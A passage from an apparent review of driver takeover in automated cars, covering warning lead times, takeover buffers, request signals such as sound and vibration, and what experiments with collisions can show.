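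Drivers who decide late to change lanes need more sideways acceleration to complete the manoeuvre. To move 3.5 metres into the next lane along a smooth S-shaped path in *T* seconds, a car needs a peak sideways acceleration of about 2π × 3.5/*T*². The peak is a mild 1.4 m/s² over four seconds but 5.5 m/s² over two, which would alarm passengers and could exceed the grip of the tyres on a wet road. Two drivers with the same takeover time could therefore differ by a factor of four in peak sideways acceleration if one took two seconds longer to decide on the lane change after touching the brake.

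### How long the recovery lasts

Researchers have concentrated on the start of the takeover. In the 71 papers that Cao and colleagues reviewed, 30 teams timed when the driver switched off the automation and 25 timed the first manoeuvre, but only three timed how long the driver took to finish changing lanes. The time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready cannot be used to predict in which situations they will drive badly because, as Liang and colleagues report from Zeeb and colleagues (2016), it hardly changes between situations.

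Recovery also involves several tasks that run at different speeds. In the standard three-level division of driving that Merat and colleagues use, drivers correct steering and speed within fractions of a second, plan manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds or minutes, and choose a route over minutes or hours. A driver can hold the lane steadily again without knowing that the next lane ends in 500 metres, so lane position would indicate a full recovery too early.

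The length of the recording also changes the score. Suppose a driver's lane position has a standard deviation of 0.40 metres in the first ten seconds after the takeover and 0.20 metres in the next 50. If the average position stays the same, the standard deviation over the full minute is about 0.24 metres, which hides most of the early wandering. An experimenter who wants to know when steering settles should report lane position in successive short windows, alongside the same driver's values from ordinary manual driving.

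### Awareness, spare capacity and the driver's own rating

Few studies have compared drivers' response times, driving quality and ratings of their own driving in the same takeovers. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) did so with 57 people at Delft University of Technology. They used a driving simulator without a moving platform and drove on a two-lane motorway with a 100 km/h limit. Each person took over nine times, with no traffic, light traffic or heavier traffic, and after an easier or harder memory task. The car requested each takeover seven seconds before it would reach a crash site in its lane, using three beeps and a text on the windscreen, and the driver had to change lanes to avoid the site.

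The drivers rated their situation awareness and spare capacity after each takeover, and eye-tracking glasses provided further indicators of both. Spare capacity is what drivers think they can handle minus what the situation demands, so a novice driving between lorries has little.

Liang, Kästle and colleagues analysed 466 takeovers. They trained machine-learning models to predict each score from the driver's age, experience and driving style, then added the data on awareness or spare capacity and measured how much the prediction error fell. The table shows this reduction, with results that were not statistically significant in brackets.

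| Score | Adding situation awareness | Adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to look at the road | 9.7% | (1.2%) |
| Time to press the button for manual driving | 9.2% | (2.8%) |
| Takeover time | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Largest steering angle | (3.4%) | 10.0% |
| Hardest acceleration | (0.7%) | 13.9% |
| Hardest braking | (2.6%) | 13.1% |
| Minimum time to collision | (none) | (3.0%) |
| Driver's sense of risk | 13.0% | 25.9% |
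| Driver's satisfaction | 16.3% | 37.1% |

Drivers looked up and pressed the button sooner if they were more alert and had looked at the road more often. Adding data on their spare capacity to the model improved these predictions little. However, drivers with little spare capacity steered, accelerated and braked more violently, and data on awareness made no significant difference to predictions of the manoeuvre. A quick response and a controlled manoeuvre therefore seem to depend on partly different things.

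Liang, Kästle and colleagues treat awareness and spare capacity as separate causes, but their measurements overlap. Their awareness questionnaire includes "spare attention", the attention a driver has available minus the attention the situation demands, which is close to the definition of spare capacity. Earlier experiments they cite link better awareness to safer takeovers and fewer crashes. Their own result does not refute this, because a model with spare capacity in it may already include much of the information that awareness would have added.

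A simpler possible explanation for the strong link between spare capacity and satisfaction is that the same person rated both just after the same takeover. A driver who has just avoided a crash neatly will probably report feeling both capable and satisfied.

Minimum time to collision was the only measure that neither awareness nor spare capacity helped to predict. Liang, Kästle and colleagues suggest that some inexperienced drivers take over abruptly and so end up with a *longer* minimum time to collision. The hard braker in the calculation above shows the same pattern, which is a good reason never to use this measure alone.

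Mirror checks are hard to interpret too. Cao and colleagues take an early look at the side mirror as a sign that the driver is gathering information quickly. In Delft, the drivers who looked at the mirrors more often and for longer also steered and braked harder, which Liang, Kästle and colleagues interpret as a sign of overload. Heavier traffic could also explain this pattern, because it gives drivers more to check and less room, and the models did not include traffic density.

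Drivers' own ratings can make unsafe takeovers look good. Drivers who checked the mirrors only briefly, rated their own takeover skills highly and were comfortable with risk tended to be more satisfied with how they had driven. A carmaker that surveys its customers about takeovers could therefore get its best ratings from people who change lanes without looking properly.

### Eyes on the road and still a collision

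Victor and colleagues tested 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving, using a Volvo XC90 on a track. The car followed a robot-controlled car at about 70 km/h for half an hour, and experimental software kept its lane and distance almost perfectly. Then the car in front swerved and revealed a stationary balloon car or a filled garbage bag about three seconds ahead. The drivers had been told to supervise throughout, as in Level 2 driving, and their car issued no takeover request.

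The 30 drivers in the opening experiment got only brief instructions, and their car braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven of them had at some point looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Six steered to avoid it, but only one did so before the automatic braking began.

In the next experiment, the car did not brake for the bag, so the 16 drivers had to act. They had read a manual that explained their duty to supervise, and the car warned them when they looked away. The warnings kept the drivers from looking away for more than eight seconds. Five drivers still hit the bag, and all five were looking at the road ahead throughout the last five seconds.

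About a week before the drive in the last experiment, Victor's team gave 60 drivers classroom training on what the car could not do. The car reminded half of them to keep their hands on the wheel as well as their eyes on the road. Across these two experiments, 21 of 76 drivers crashed (28%), which leaves 16 crashes among the 60 trained drivers (27%). The more thorough training and the hands-on reminders did little to prevent crashes.

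In the experiment with 16 drivers, all 11 who avoided the bag had grabbed the wheel in the last five seconds, and none of the five who hit it had their hands there. The drivers who avoided it may have grabbed the wheel because they had already decided to act, so this result doesn't show that having hands on the wheel prevents crashes. Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, found that requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to their response. Drivers who crashed were later at every step of the response.

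### Not seeing, not understanding and expecting the car to cope

These experiments support three explanations for poor takeovers, and they support them to different degrees.

The driver may not have seen the hazard. Merat and colleagues cite simulator studies in which drivers looked less at the road and more at other tasks as the level of automation rose. They also list failures to check mirrors before changing lanes. Victor's opening experiment shows how inattentive drivers can become within 30 minutes when nothing prompts them. Failure to see the hazard is the problem a takeover request addresses most directly, since a loud sound brings most people's eyes back to the road, but it cannot explain the five crashes with the bag.

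A driver can also see a hazard without working out in time what it means. Endsley and Kiris's experiment supports this for decisions, since people who were less aware of the situation decided more slowly after the failure. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* gives some support from a driving simulator. Drivers who let the car steer started their first relevant manoeuvre later than those who steered themselves, and came closer to a collision. Automation had no consistent effect on how soon they first looked at the hazard. The only significant difference was in a scene with a pedestrian who never stepped out, and the experimenters suspect it was due to chance. The delay therefore seems to have come mostly after the first look.

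The remaining explanation is that the driver sees the hazard, understands it and expects the car to deal with it. Victor's five drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at an average of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for the 11 who avoided the bag. Pipkorn and colleagues also found that only drivers with high trust crashed. One of Victor's participants was about to steer around the bag but held back because they believed the car would do so. Two of the five who crashed said they had decided not to intervene.

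These data don't clearly separate a failure to understand from misplaced trust. Four of the five drivers said they hadn't noticed the bag before the car in front swerved, although their eyes had been on it when it was briefly visible 14 seconds before the car reached it. Some said they realised too late that they had to act, and some were unsure what a supervisor was supposed to do. These accounts come from questionnaires and interviews after the event, when a driver who has just run over a bag may prefer to say "I trusted the car" rather than "I froze". A stronger test would be to ask drivers, before the hazard appears, what they think the car can handle, and then see whether their answers predict who crashes.

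The evidence on trust applies only partly to Level 3 cars. A takeover request alerts drivers that the car cannot cope, so it should remove much of the false expectation that Victor's drivers had. But the car can issue a request only if it detects the problem. If it misses a garbage bag, the driver gets no warning, and at Level 3 that driver may legitimately be watching a film.

The results also give less reason to hope that keeping people partly involved will solve the problem. Victor's drivers were supposed to supervise the car, and after the warnings most of them did watch the road. But watching was all they had to do for half an hour, while the car made almost no mistakes. Endsley and Kiris's account of passive processing would predict trouble in this situation, whatever the drivers' instructions were.

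### What collisions in an experiment can show

A collision is clearly a bad outcome, but the collision rate depends more than the other measures on the experimenter, who chooses the obstacle, the speed and the time available. Giving drivers one second less to respond will raise the collision rate in any car. Collision rates, like takeover times, can therefore be compared only between groups of drivers who meet the same hazard under the same conditions.

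Small samples limit even those comparisons. Five crashes among 16 drivers is a rate of 31%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 59%. An experiment with 60 drivers and no collisions would be compatible with a true rate of 5%. An experimenter would need about 130 drivers for each design to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that a new design halves the collision rate from 28% to 14%. This is one reason most teams use continuous measures such as time to collision, which differ between drivers even when nobody crashes.

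Drivers in experiments also know they are safe. Some of Victor's participants, who were in a real car, remarked that this was a controlled test and that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. Simulators are safer still. A simulator without a moving platform, like the one in Delft, also lacks the forces drivers feel when braking or swerving. Merat and colleagues count these forces among the cues drivers use for control, so peak braking in such a simulator may differ from peak braking on a road.

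A collision rate from an experiment is not a crash rate on the road either. Victor and colleagues cite Swedish data in which a crash with severe or fatal injuries happened once every 126 million kilometres on motorways. To compare an automated car with that figure, an analyst would need to know how often the car gets into a critical situation as well as how often drivers fail in it:

Collisions per kilometre = critical handbacks per kilometre × share of them that end in a collision

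If a car had one critical handback every 100,000 kilometres and 1% of these ended in a collision, it would have one collision every 10 million kilometres from failed handbacks alone. Most of these collisions would probably not cause severe injuries. Simulators can help estimate the share of handbacks that fail, with the reservations above, but estimates of how often critical handbacks occur have to come from cars in traffic.

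## Choosing how many seconds of warning to give

The share of critical handbacks that end in a collision depends partly on how early the car issues its takeover request, which the designer can influence. With a short time budget, drivers have to brake or swerve before they know what is around them. A long budget requires the car to recognise the problem from further away, and some researchers think it also makes drivers less attentive.

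### How seven seconds became the usual figure

Researchers who test distracted drivers commonly give them seven seconds of warning, and many cite *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back* by Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013). In that experiment, 32 BMW employees with an average age of 28 sat in a simulator on a moving platform. The car drove itself at 120 km/h along a three-lane motorway while they worked on a visual task on a tablet. The experimenters had told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a request. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved and revealed a crash in their lane just as the request came. Half the drivers had five seconds before impact and half had seven. A separate group met the same crash while driving by hand, without a warning sound.

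Drivers given seven seconds of warning made their first deliberate input 0.8 seconds later on average than those given five, so they had 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre. Three drivers in the five-second group stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

Drivers given seven seconds to take over still did much worse than people driving by hand. Their peak acceleration, which combines braking and swerving, averaged 5.7 m/s², compared with 1.8 m/s² for manual drivers with the same seven seconds. Even manual drivers with five seconds averaged 2.9 m/s². Only a minority in either takeover group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The next lane was empty, but Gold and colleagues warned that a car in the blind spot could have caused accidents in both groups. They inferred from the harsh manoeuvres and missing checks that two more seconds could not make up for having been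 out of the loop, though they did not measure situation awareness directly.

The analysis covered only 15 drivers given five seconds of warning and 13 given seven, after excluding four who had noticed the crash early. Peak acceleration was 6.8 m/s² with five seconds and 5.7 m/s² with seven. This difference was not statistically significant, but both groups differed significantly from the manual drivers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that seven seconds is too short than that seven is better than five.

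Seven seconds began as a lower limit and became a default. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2015 review of eleven studies that treated less than seven seconds as insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and a 2017 review of 17 studies that considered ten seconds adequate. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers’ Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* describes "considerable debate" about the best lead time, and its experiment used seven seconds. Using a common value makes experiments easier to compare, but that isn't a reason for a carmaker to adopt it.

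Drivers probably need longer than seven seconds to work out what the traffic around them is doing. *The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers’ situation awareness* (Tan and Zhang, 2022) summarises an experiment in which people watched clips of motorway driving lasting 1 to 20 seconds and then reconstructed the traffic. They got no better at placing the other cars once the clips reached 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. Drivers need to judge relative speed when a car is approaching from behind in the next lane.

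### What later experimenters recommended

Liang and colleagues list eleven experiments with the time budgets each team tested and recommended. The first row is Gold's experiment, and the last column gives the takeover buffer that the recommended budget would have left.

| Year | Budgets tested (s) | Recommended (s) | Speed (km/h) | Buffer (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5, 7 | At least 7 | 120 | 4.1 |
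| 2015 | 2, 5, 8 | 5 | 72 | Not known |
| 2015 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 6.5 |
| 2016 | 7 | More than 7 | 120 | 3.9 |
| 2017 | 4.5, 7.5 | 7.5 | 72 | 5.6 |
| 2018 | 3, 6, 10, 15, 30, 60 | 10 | Not given | 7.5 |
| 2020 | 4, 7 | 7 | 130 | 4.5 |
| 2021 | 4, 8 | 8 | 110 | 5.2 |
| 2022 | 4, 7 | 7 | 97 | 5.2 |
| 2023 | 5, 8, 10 | At least 8 | 64 | 5.6 |
| 2024 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 15 | 60 | 11.9 |

Recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the research teams tested different people in different situations. A warning time that suits an alert driver on an empty road will not suit a tired one in traffic.

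The teams also judged success differently. The 2018 team wanted takeovers that were efficient as well as safe, and accepted ten seconds. Another team, not in the table, asked older drivers how they felt about the takeover and found that they preferred 45 seconds to 15.

The right warning time also depends on speed. Liang and colleagues cite researchers who found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. This is partly because a faster car needs to start braking earlier. A car braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, which it would cover in *v*/2*a* seconds at its original speed. At 4 m/s², the driver therefore has to start braking at least 2.8 seconds before the obstacle at 80 km/h and 4.5 seconds before it at 130 km/h. A lane change takes about the same time at either speed, so the extra time matters most when the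 next lane is full and the driver has to brake.

The recommendations also depend on which budgets the teams chose to test. In eight of the eleven experiments, the team recommended the longest budget it had tested or a longer one, and two of those eight teams had tested only one budget. An experiment that compares four and seven seconds can show that seven is better, but not that seven is enough.

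Warnings longer than most of those in the table may still bring benefits. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, compared requests that came 18 and 9 seconds before a possible collision, in a scene where the car ahead left the lane, and concluded that earlier requests allow safer responses. *PADA-AD Test* reports that when the warning was cut from 8 to 5.5 seconds, drivers tended even more strongly to brake first, and they reacted faster and harder. The two warning times came from separate experiments, in which the speed of the traffic behind also differed, so this is weaker evidence than a single experiment testing both.

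### Takeover time plus a buffer

In their review, Liang and colleagues argue that a fixed warning time cannot suit every driver and situation. They propose that the car predict the driver's takeover time and add a preset buffer, which also takes some pressure off the driver.

To estimate a suitable buffer, they subtracted takeover times from recommended time budgets in ten of the eleven experiments, since the remaining team had not reported takeover times. The mean buffer was 6.00 seconds and the mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

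This result depends heavily on one experiment, whose recommendation of 15 seconds at 60 km/h includes a buffer of almost 12 seconds. Without that experiment, the mean falls to 5.3 seconds. The mean also largely reflects which budgets the teams chose to test, because most recommended the longest one they had tried. Another team that Liang and colleagues cite varied the buffer directly, giving drivers 3, 4, 5 or 6 seconds after the takeover. Four seconds was the shortest buffer that met the team's limit on collisions.

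Drivers take over more slowly when they have more warning, so each extra second of warning adds less than a second to the buffer. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites evidence that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to takeover time. At that rate, two more seconds of buffer would require 2.5 to 2.9 more seconds of warning. Gold's drivers slowed even more, taking about 0.4 seconds longer for each additional second of warning.

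### Whether a request can come too early

Liang and colleagues describe the relationship between time budget and takeover outcome as an inverted U, in which the outcome improves as the budget grows beyond the takeover time, peaks, and then declines gradually. They give several reasons for the decline, including drivers who mistake an early request for a false alarm and handbacks that become inefficient. They do not expect safety to fall much past the peak, but their measure of outcome includes the driver's experience, so it can decline even if no one is in more danger. They call the relationship qualitative and propose experiments to test it.

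The sources they cite provide only weak support for the decline. For the false alarms, they cite the 2022 experiment in the table, but its drivers had either four or seven seconds of warning, so it cannot show how people respond to 20 or 30. They also cite Gold and colleagues for the harm to drivers' experience, although Gold's team tested no warning longer than seven seconds.

Some better evidence comes from a 2025 experiment on two-stage warnings, in which a first signal prepares the driver and a second requires action. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that drivers in the experiment were most satisfied with an interval of seven seconds, and paid more attention to the non-driving task when the interval was nine seconds. This suggests that drivers can drift back to what they were doing, but the reported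 drop was in satisfaction.

Tan and Zhang tested a much wider range of warnings, from 6 to 60 seconds before a motorway exit. In a supervised web experiment, 31 people played a mobile game while the car drove and pressed the space bar to take over. The experimenters measured how much each person knew about the traffic at that moment. Each person experienced all twelve warning times in random order. Technical problems spoiled one person's data, leaving 30 people for the analysis. Tan and Zhang had predicted that people with very long warnings would go back to the game and lose awareness.

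Awareness improved with longer warnings and levelled off at lead times of 16 to 30 seconds, but people's response times kept rising with lead times up to 60 seconds. Tan and Zhang recommend 16 to 30 seconds for awareness, or 25 to 30 if the designer also considers how ready people felt, their workload and their trust. The upper limit allows for the possibility that awareness declines with very long warnings, but the main finding is a plateau. Even with extra time, some people took over early without enough awareness.

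There is good reason to think that extra seconds eventually stop helping, but much less evidence that they do harm. The 16 to 30 second range still needs to be confirmed in a car or a good simulator, because a space bar is a poor substitute for a steering wheel. Even so, a designer can choose a warning in that range for a planned exit.

For unplanned events, designers have a different reason to avoid very early requests. A car that issues a request at the limit of its sensor range has less information about the problem, so it will sometimes interrupt the driver for something it could have handled. These would be real false alarms, and drivers who got many of them might start to ignore requests.

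### Fitting the budget to the driver

Liang and colleagues ran their 2025 experiment at Delft to find which time buffer works best and to design a time budget that adapts to the driver. The 57 people, the simulator and the seven-second warning match those in the Delft study of awareness and spare capacity, so the two papers probably analyse the same drives. Traffic density was 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre, and the memory task had three levels of difficulty. After each takeover, drivers used a slider to show how many seconds more or less they would have liked.

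No drivers crashed, but in denser traffic they braked and steered harder, came closer to the obstacle, felt more at risk and were more likely to find the time too short. The memory task had less effect. It also brought drivers closer to the obstacle and made them feel less safe and less satisfied, but it did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered.

Liang and colleagues then compared takeovers with different buffers. Drivers were most satisfied, and their sense of risk was close to its lowest, when they had five to six seconds left after taking over. How close drivers came to the obstacle, measured in time, and their largest steering angle did not differ significantly between buffers of four, five and six seconds. They concluded that a buffer of about five to six seconds is best.

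The experiment does not support that conclusion well, because it did not vary the buffer. Every request came seven seconds before the crash site, so a driver had six seconds left only by taking over after one second. The experiment therefore compares quick takeovers with slow ones, and quick drivers may do better because they are more skilled, more alert or in easier traffic. Giving slow drivers more time would not necessarily make them perform like quick ones. The experiment also did not test buffers longer than seven seconds.

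The drivers' preferences provide more direct information. Most wanted a budget longer than seven seconds, and those who took longer to resume control wanted more time:

Preferred budget = 0.86 × median takeover time + 6.14 seconds

The median preferred buffer was 6.35 seconds for drivers who took over within about three seconds and 5.30 seconds for slower drivers. Liang and colleagues used these medians in a rule where the car adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of three seconds or less and 5.30 seconds to a longer one.

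At the boundary, the rule gives slower drivers less warning than faster ones. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds of warning, while a driver with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. The warning does not return to 9.35 seconds until the predicted takeover time reaches 4.05 seconds. A designer should smooth out this drop, for example by using the fitted line.

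The rule was checked only against what the same drivers had said they wanted. Its average error was 13% lower than that of a fixed seven-second budget. Since most drivers had asked for more than seven seconds, a fixed nine-second budget might have achieved much of that reduction without any prediction. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in the experiment drove with an adaptive budget. They also exclude sudden events, such as another car cutting in, where the automated car has to act or issue the request at once.

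To use such a rule, the car has to predict takeover time before it issues the request. The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues compares the kinds of data it could use:

| What the car would measure | How | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic and road | Radar, laser scanners, satellite positioning | Widely tested |
| Its own limits and the time left | System records | Widely tested |
| Whether hands and feet are ready | Steering and pedal sensors | Widely tested |
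| Age, experience and habits | Questionnaires, past drives | Mixed results |
| Where the driver is looking | Cabin cameras | Early |
| Mental state | Wearable sensors, such as heart-rate trackers | Early |

The review's table lists visual attention, which cameras track, as an emerging measure, while its text calls it ready for use. The inconsistency matters because cameras are the most obvious way to tell that a driver is reading.

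The car also needs to predict a time that nearly all drivers doing the same thing would meet, rather than the average, or the buffer has to be large enough to cover the slow ones. Two drivers who are both reading may need three and eight seconds, and a car that predicts four for each will leave the second without enough time. The prediction may also be out of date if the driver picks up a phone before the request.

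### A worked example: reading at 130 km/h

In the experiment whose older readers took 4.33 seconds on average, the young readers took 3.61 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. To estimate how many of them would need much longer, a designer can again assume a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. With mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, that curve has:

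- variance σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) = 0.220, so σ = 0.469;
- mean μ = ln *m* − σ²/2 = 1.174.

A seven-second takeover is then (ln 7 − 1.174)/0.469 = 1.65 standard deviations above the mean of the curve, and about 5% of drivers take longer. Ten seconds is 2.41 standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.8% of drivers, or one in 125, take longer.

A driver who touches the wheel just before the car reaches the obstacle has taken over too late, so the designer also needs to know how many drivers take the wheel with enough time left to respond. The table sets this buffer at four seconds, the shortest that met the collision limit in the experiment described above.

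| Time budget | Has not taken over in time | Has less than 4 s left | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 5% | 56% | 117 m | 253 m |
| 10 s | 0.8% | 9% | 167 m | 361 m |
| 12 s | 0.3% | 3% | 200 m | 433 m |
| 15 s | 0.05% | 0.5% | 250 m | 542 m |

Seven seconds of warning therefore looks tolerable if the designer counts only drivers who fail to take over, but poor if drivers also need four seconds to manoeuvre. Mercedes-Benz chose ten seconds for its Level 3 system, and the same figure appears in the UN rules. Ten seconds is enough for most drivers who are reading when the warning comes, but it still leaves one in eleven of them with a short buffer.

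These percentages are rough. The readers were in no hurry, and some could probably have answered faster in an emergency. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a finding that drivers without time pressure take a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure. But the group was young, and the calculation does not include anyone who was asleep. It also assumes the same takeover times for every time budget, although drivers tend to use some of the extra time.

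The choice of curve matters most for the slowest drivers. With the same mean and standard deviation, a gamma distribution, which is also skewed to the right, puts about 5% of drivers above seven seconds and about 0.4% above ten, half the log-normal estimate. A designer who wants to claim that only one driver in a thousand will be late needs measurements from thousands of drivers, because an estimate that far out depends on which curve is assumed.

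As the distance column shows, a car travelling at 130 km/h has to detect the limit 361 metres ahead to give ten seconds of warning. For a motorway exit it can use a map, but for an unexpected obstacle it depends on what its sensors can detect around traffic, bends and hills. If they recognise the obstacle at 200 metres, the car can give ten seconds of warning only at speeds up to 72 km/h. Zhang and colleagues recommend sensors with a longer range, or cars that warn each other, rather than new kinds of takeover request that might save a fraction of a second.

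The car can also gain time by slowing down as soon as it issues the request. At a constant 130 km/h, it reaches a point 200 metres ahead in 5.5 seconds. If it brakes steadily at 2 m/s², it takes 6.8 seconds. At 3 m/s² it takes 8.6 seconds and arrives at 37 km/h, and at about 3.3 m/s² it stops just short of that point without the driver's help. But a sudden loss of speed can endanger the traffic behind, so braking works better as a supplement to early warning than as a replacement.

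When neither sensor range nor braking provides enough time, the designer can limit how long the driver needs to take over. In the Delft paper, Liang and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to measure driver availability as the time budget minus the time the driver needs for a safe takeover. If the difference gets too small while the driver is reading, the car can slow down or prompt the driver to look up before any obstacle appears.

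## Designing the request and checking that the driver can answer

A ten-second warning helps only if the driver notices the request at once and is fit to act on it. The designer's choice of signal influences how quickly the driver notices. To check that the driver is fit to respond, the car has to monitor the driver while it drives itself.

### Sight, sound and vibration

A car can issue a request as a light or text on a display, as a sound, or as a vibration in the seat or wheel. Yoon, Kim and Ji (2019), in *The effects of takeover request modalities on highly automated car control transitions*, compared these signals, alone and combined, in a driving simulator. Before the request, their drivers talked on the phone, used a smartphone, watched a video or did nothing. Liang and colleagues list the mean takeover times for two of these activities, with the standard deviation between drivers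 in brackets:

| Signal | Phone conversation | Watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 s (1.10) | 2.42 s (1.09) |
| Vibration | 2.49 s (1.35) | 2.18 s (1.33) |
| Sound | 2.32 s (1.29) | 2.23 s (1.27) |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 s (0.91) | 1.88 s (0.80) |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 s (0.99) | 2.05 s (0.99) |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 s (1.08) | 1.97 s (0.95) |
| All three | 2.22 s (1.07) | 1.95 s (1.07) |

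A second signal saved about 0.3 seconds on average in both activities, or about 11 metres of travel at 130 km/h. A third signal saved no more time. The time needed varied far more between drivers than between signals, so a better signal can save only a small part of the time a slow driver needs.

Yoon and colleagues report that participants who were on the phone or using a smartphone sometimes failed to take over when the request was only visual. These failures are the best argument against a purely visual request, but the means do not include them.

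Another weakness of vibration alone is that response times varied more than with the visual signal among drivers on the phone, although they were slightly shorter on average. If takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, one in twenty of these drivers would need more than 5.0 seconds after a vibration and more than 4.6 seconds after a visual signal. Results also differ between laboratories on how the single signals rank by speed, and some experimenters have found sound the slowest. The case for combining two signals is stronger than the case for any one of them.

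In *General Safety Regulation*, a review for the European Commission, Huysamen, Collins and Wardle (2021) found seven papers that reported the time within which 95% of drivers had responded. That time was longer than ten seconds in four papers. They attributed one of these results to a purely visual request. The other three papers involved a reading task, little urgency or up to 30 seconds to respond.

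The kind of sound matters too. *Multimodal Displays for Take-over in Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2019) reports an experiment in which the car added different sounds to a text message while drivers played a game. Speech and earcons (short tunes with an agreed meaning) gave the best performance and acceptance. Spearcons (spoken phrases sped up until they barely sound like speech) did worst.

### What happens if the driver does not react

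Most designers make the takeover signal stronger over time, and the UN rules require it. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator experiment on drivers who had been asleep, run at the Würzburg Institute for Traffic Sciences. The request began with a red steering wheel on the instrument display, a tone and a spoken announcement. The tone repeated every five seconds and became continuous after 25 seconds. At 30 seconds an alarm sounded and the car stopped.

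A designer cannot use such a sequence when the driver has only seven seconds to take over, because the driver would reach the obstacle during the second tone. An urgent request has to start with at least two strong signals, which leaves only the wording or the pitch to intensify. A designer could also make escalation depend on what the driver is doing instead of on elapsed time. If the camera shows the driver still looking at a phone after two seconds, the car can raise the volume, and it can stay quiet for a driver who already has both hands on the wheel.

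### Saying how soon, why and where

For a planned limit such as a motorway exit, the car can give notice well before the driver has to respond. Huysamen and colleagues report that Thatcham, the British insurers' research centre, recommends a countdown for this notice. In *Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions*, Pfleging gave drivers either a countdown or a shrinking bar while they were busy with the car's central screen or a smartphone. The takeover request followed separately, with a sound and a warning projected onto the windscreen.

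Liang and colleagues give a reason for separating the notice from the request. They divide the takeover buffer into a safety buffer, which the driver needs to finish braking or changing lanes, and a comfort buffer, when no action is needed yet. Early notice lengthens the comfort buffer, which makes the handback less stressful but no safer if the driver spends the extra time on the video. A countdown also encourages drivers to wait until it ends, and a designer will see this when takeover times grow along with the notice.

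A request can also state its reason. In a German experiment on tired drivers, the car displayed only a general message that the system had identified a situation in which the driver had to intervene. The reason was the onset of heavy rain, and five seconds later the car ahead braked from 120 to 80 km/h. A message that mentioned the rain would have given drivers cause to watch for braking cars. In the A60 trial, some of the Mercedes drivers did not understand why their system had switched off, and a stated reason might have prevented that confusion.

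Spoken messages take time, however. The announcement in Würzburg is fifteen words long in English and takes about six seconds to say at an ordinary speaking rate. That is acceptable when the driver has 30 seconds of warning, but far too long when the driver has seven. Urgent requests can be two or three words at most.

The location of the hazard is harder to convey. Huysamen and colleagues suggest displays that highlight where the hazard is or draw attention to the mirrors. Petermeijer (2017) tested sounds and vibrations from the left or right on drivers who faced a collision and had not been told what the side meant. A buzz on the left could mean that the danger is on the left or that the driver should steer left. Carmakers would have to agree on one meaning and teach it, because a driver who guesses wrong steers towards the obstacle.

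### Locking the screen

Huysamen and colleagues recommend that the car suspend whatever is playing on its own screen when it issues a takeover request. This removes a distraction, and the sudden blank screen also alerts the driver where they are looking. The recommendation is based more on guidance from a UN working group and expert opinion than on experiments.

The lock has no effect on a phone or a book. Huysamen and colleagues found that drivers with free hands can generally respond within 10 seconds, but that those holding something may need 15. They therefore propose that a car that cannot give more than 10 seconds' notice should not allow handheld tasks. To enforce this rule, the car would have to recognise a phone in the driver's hand. If the car's own screen is too restrictive, drivers may pick up a phone instead, which would slow their response.

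### What needless requests cost

A false request, for a limit that does not exist, makes the driver take over unnecessarily, which can lead to harsh braking and missed mirror checks. It also teaches the driver that requests can be wrong.

How often requests are false depends heavily on how rare real limits are. Of all the uncertain things the sensors detect, let *p* be the share that really are beyond the system. Let *h* be the share of these for which the system issues a request, and *f* the share of harmless cases for which it does so too. Then:

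Share of requests that are necessary = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose that one detection in a hundred is a real limit, and that the system issues a request for 99% of the real limits and 5% of the harmless detections. Only one request in six is then necessary. If the system waits for clearer evidence, it might issue requests for 95% of the real limits and 1% of the harmless detections. About half of the requests are then necessary, but the system misses five times as many real limits. Waiting also shortens the warning, and a car on a fast motorway travels 36 metres every second.

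Needlessly early requests cause similar trouble, since a driver who looks up and sees an empty road may take the request for a false alarm. Stating a reason, such as "exit in 800 metres", helps the driver understand why the request came while the road was still empty. A first signal that requires only a look also helps, because the driver then responds to a mistaken signal with a glance instead of a takeover.

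### Getting drowsy while the car drives

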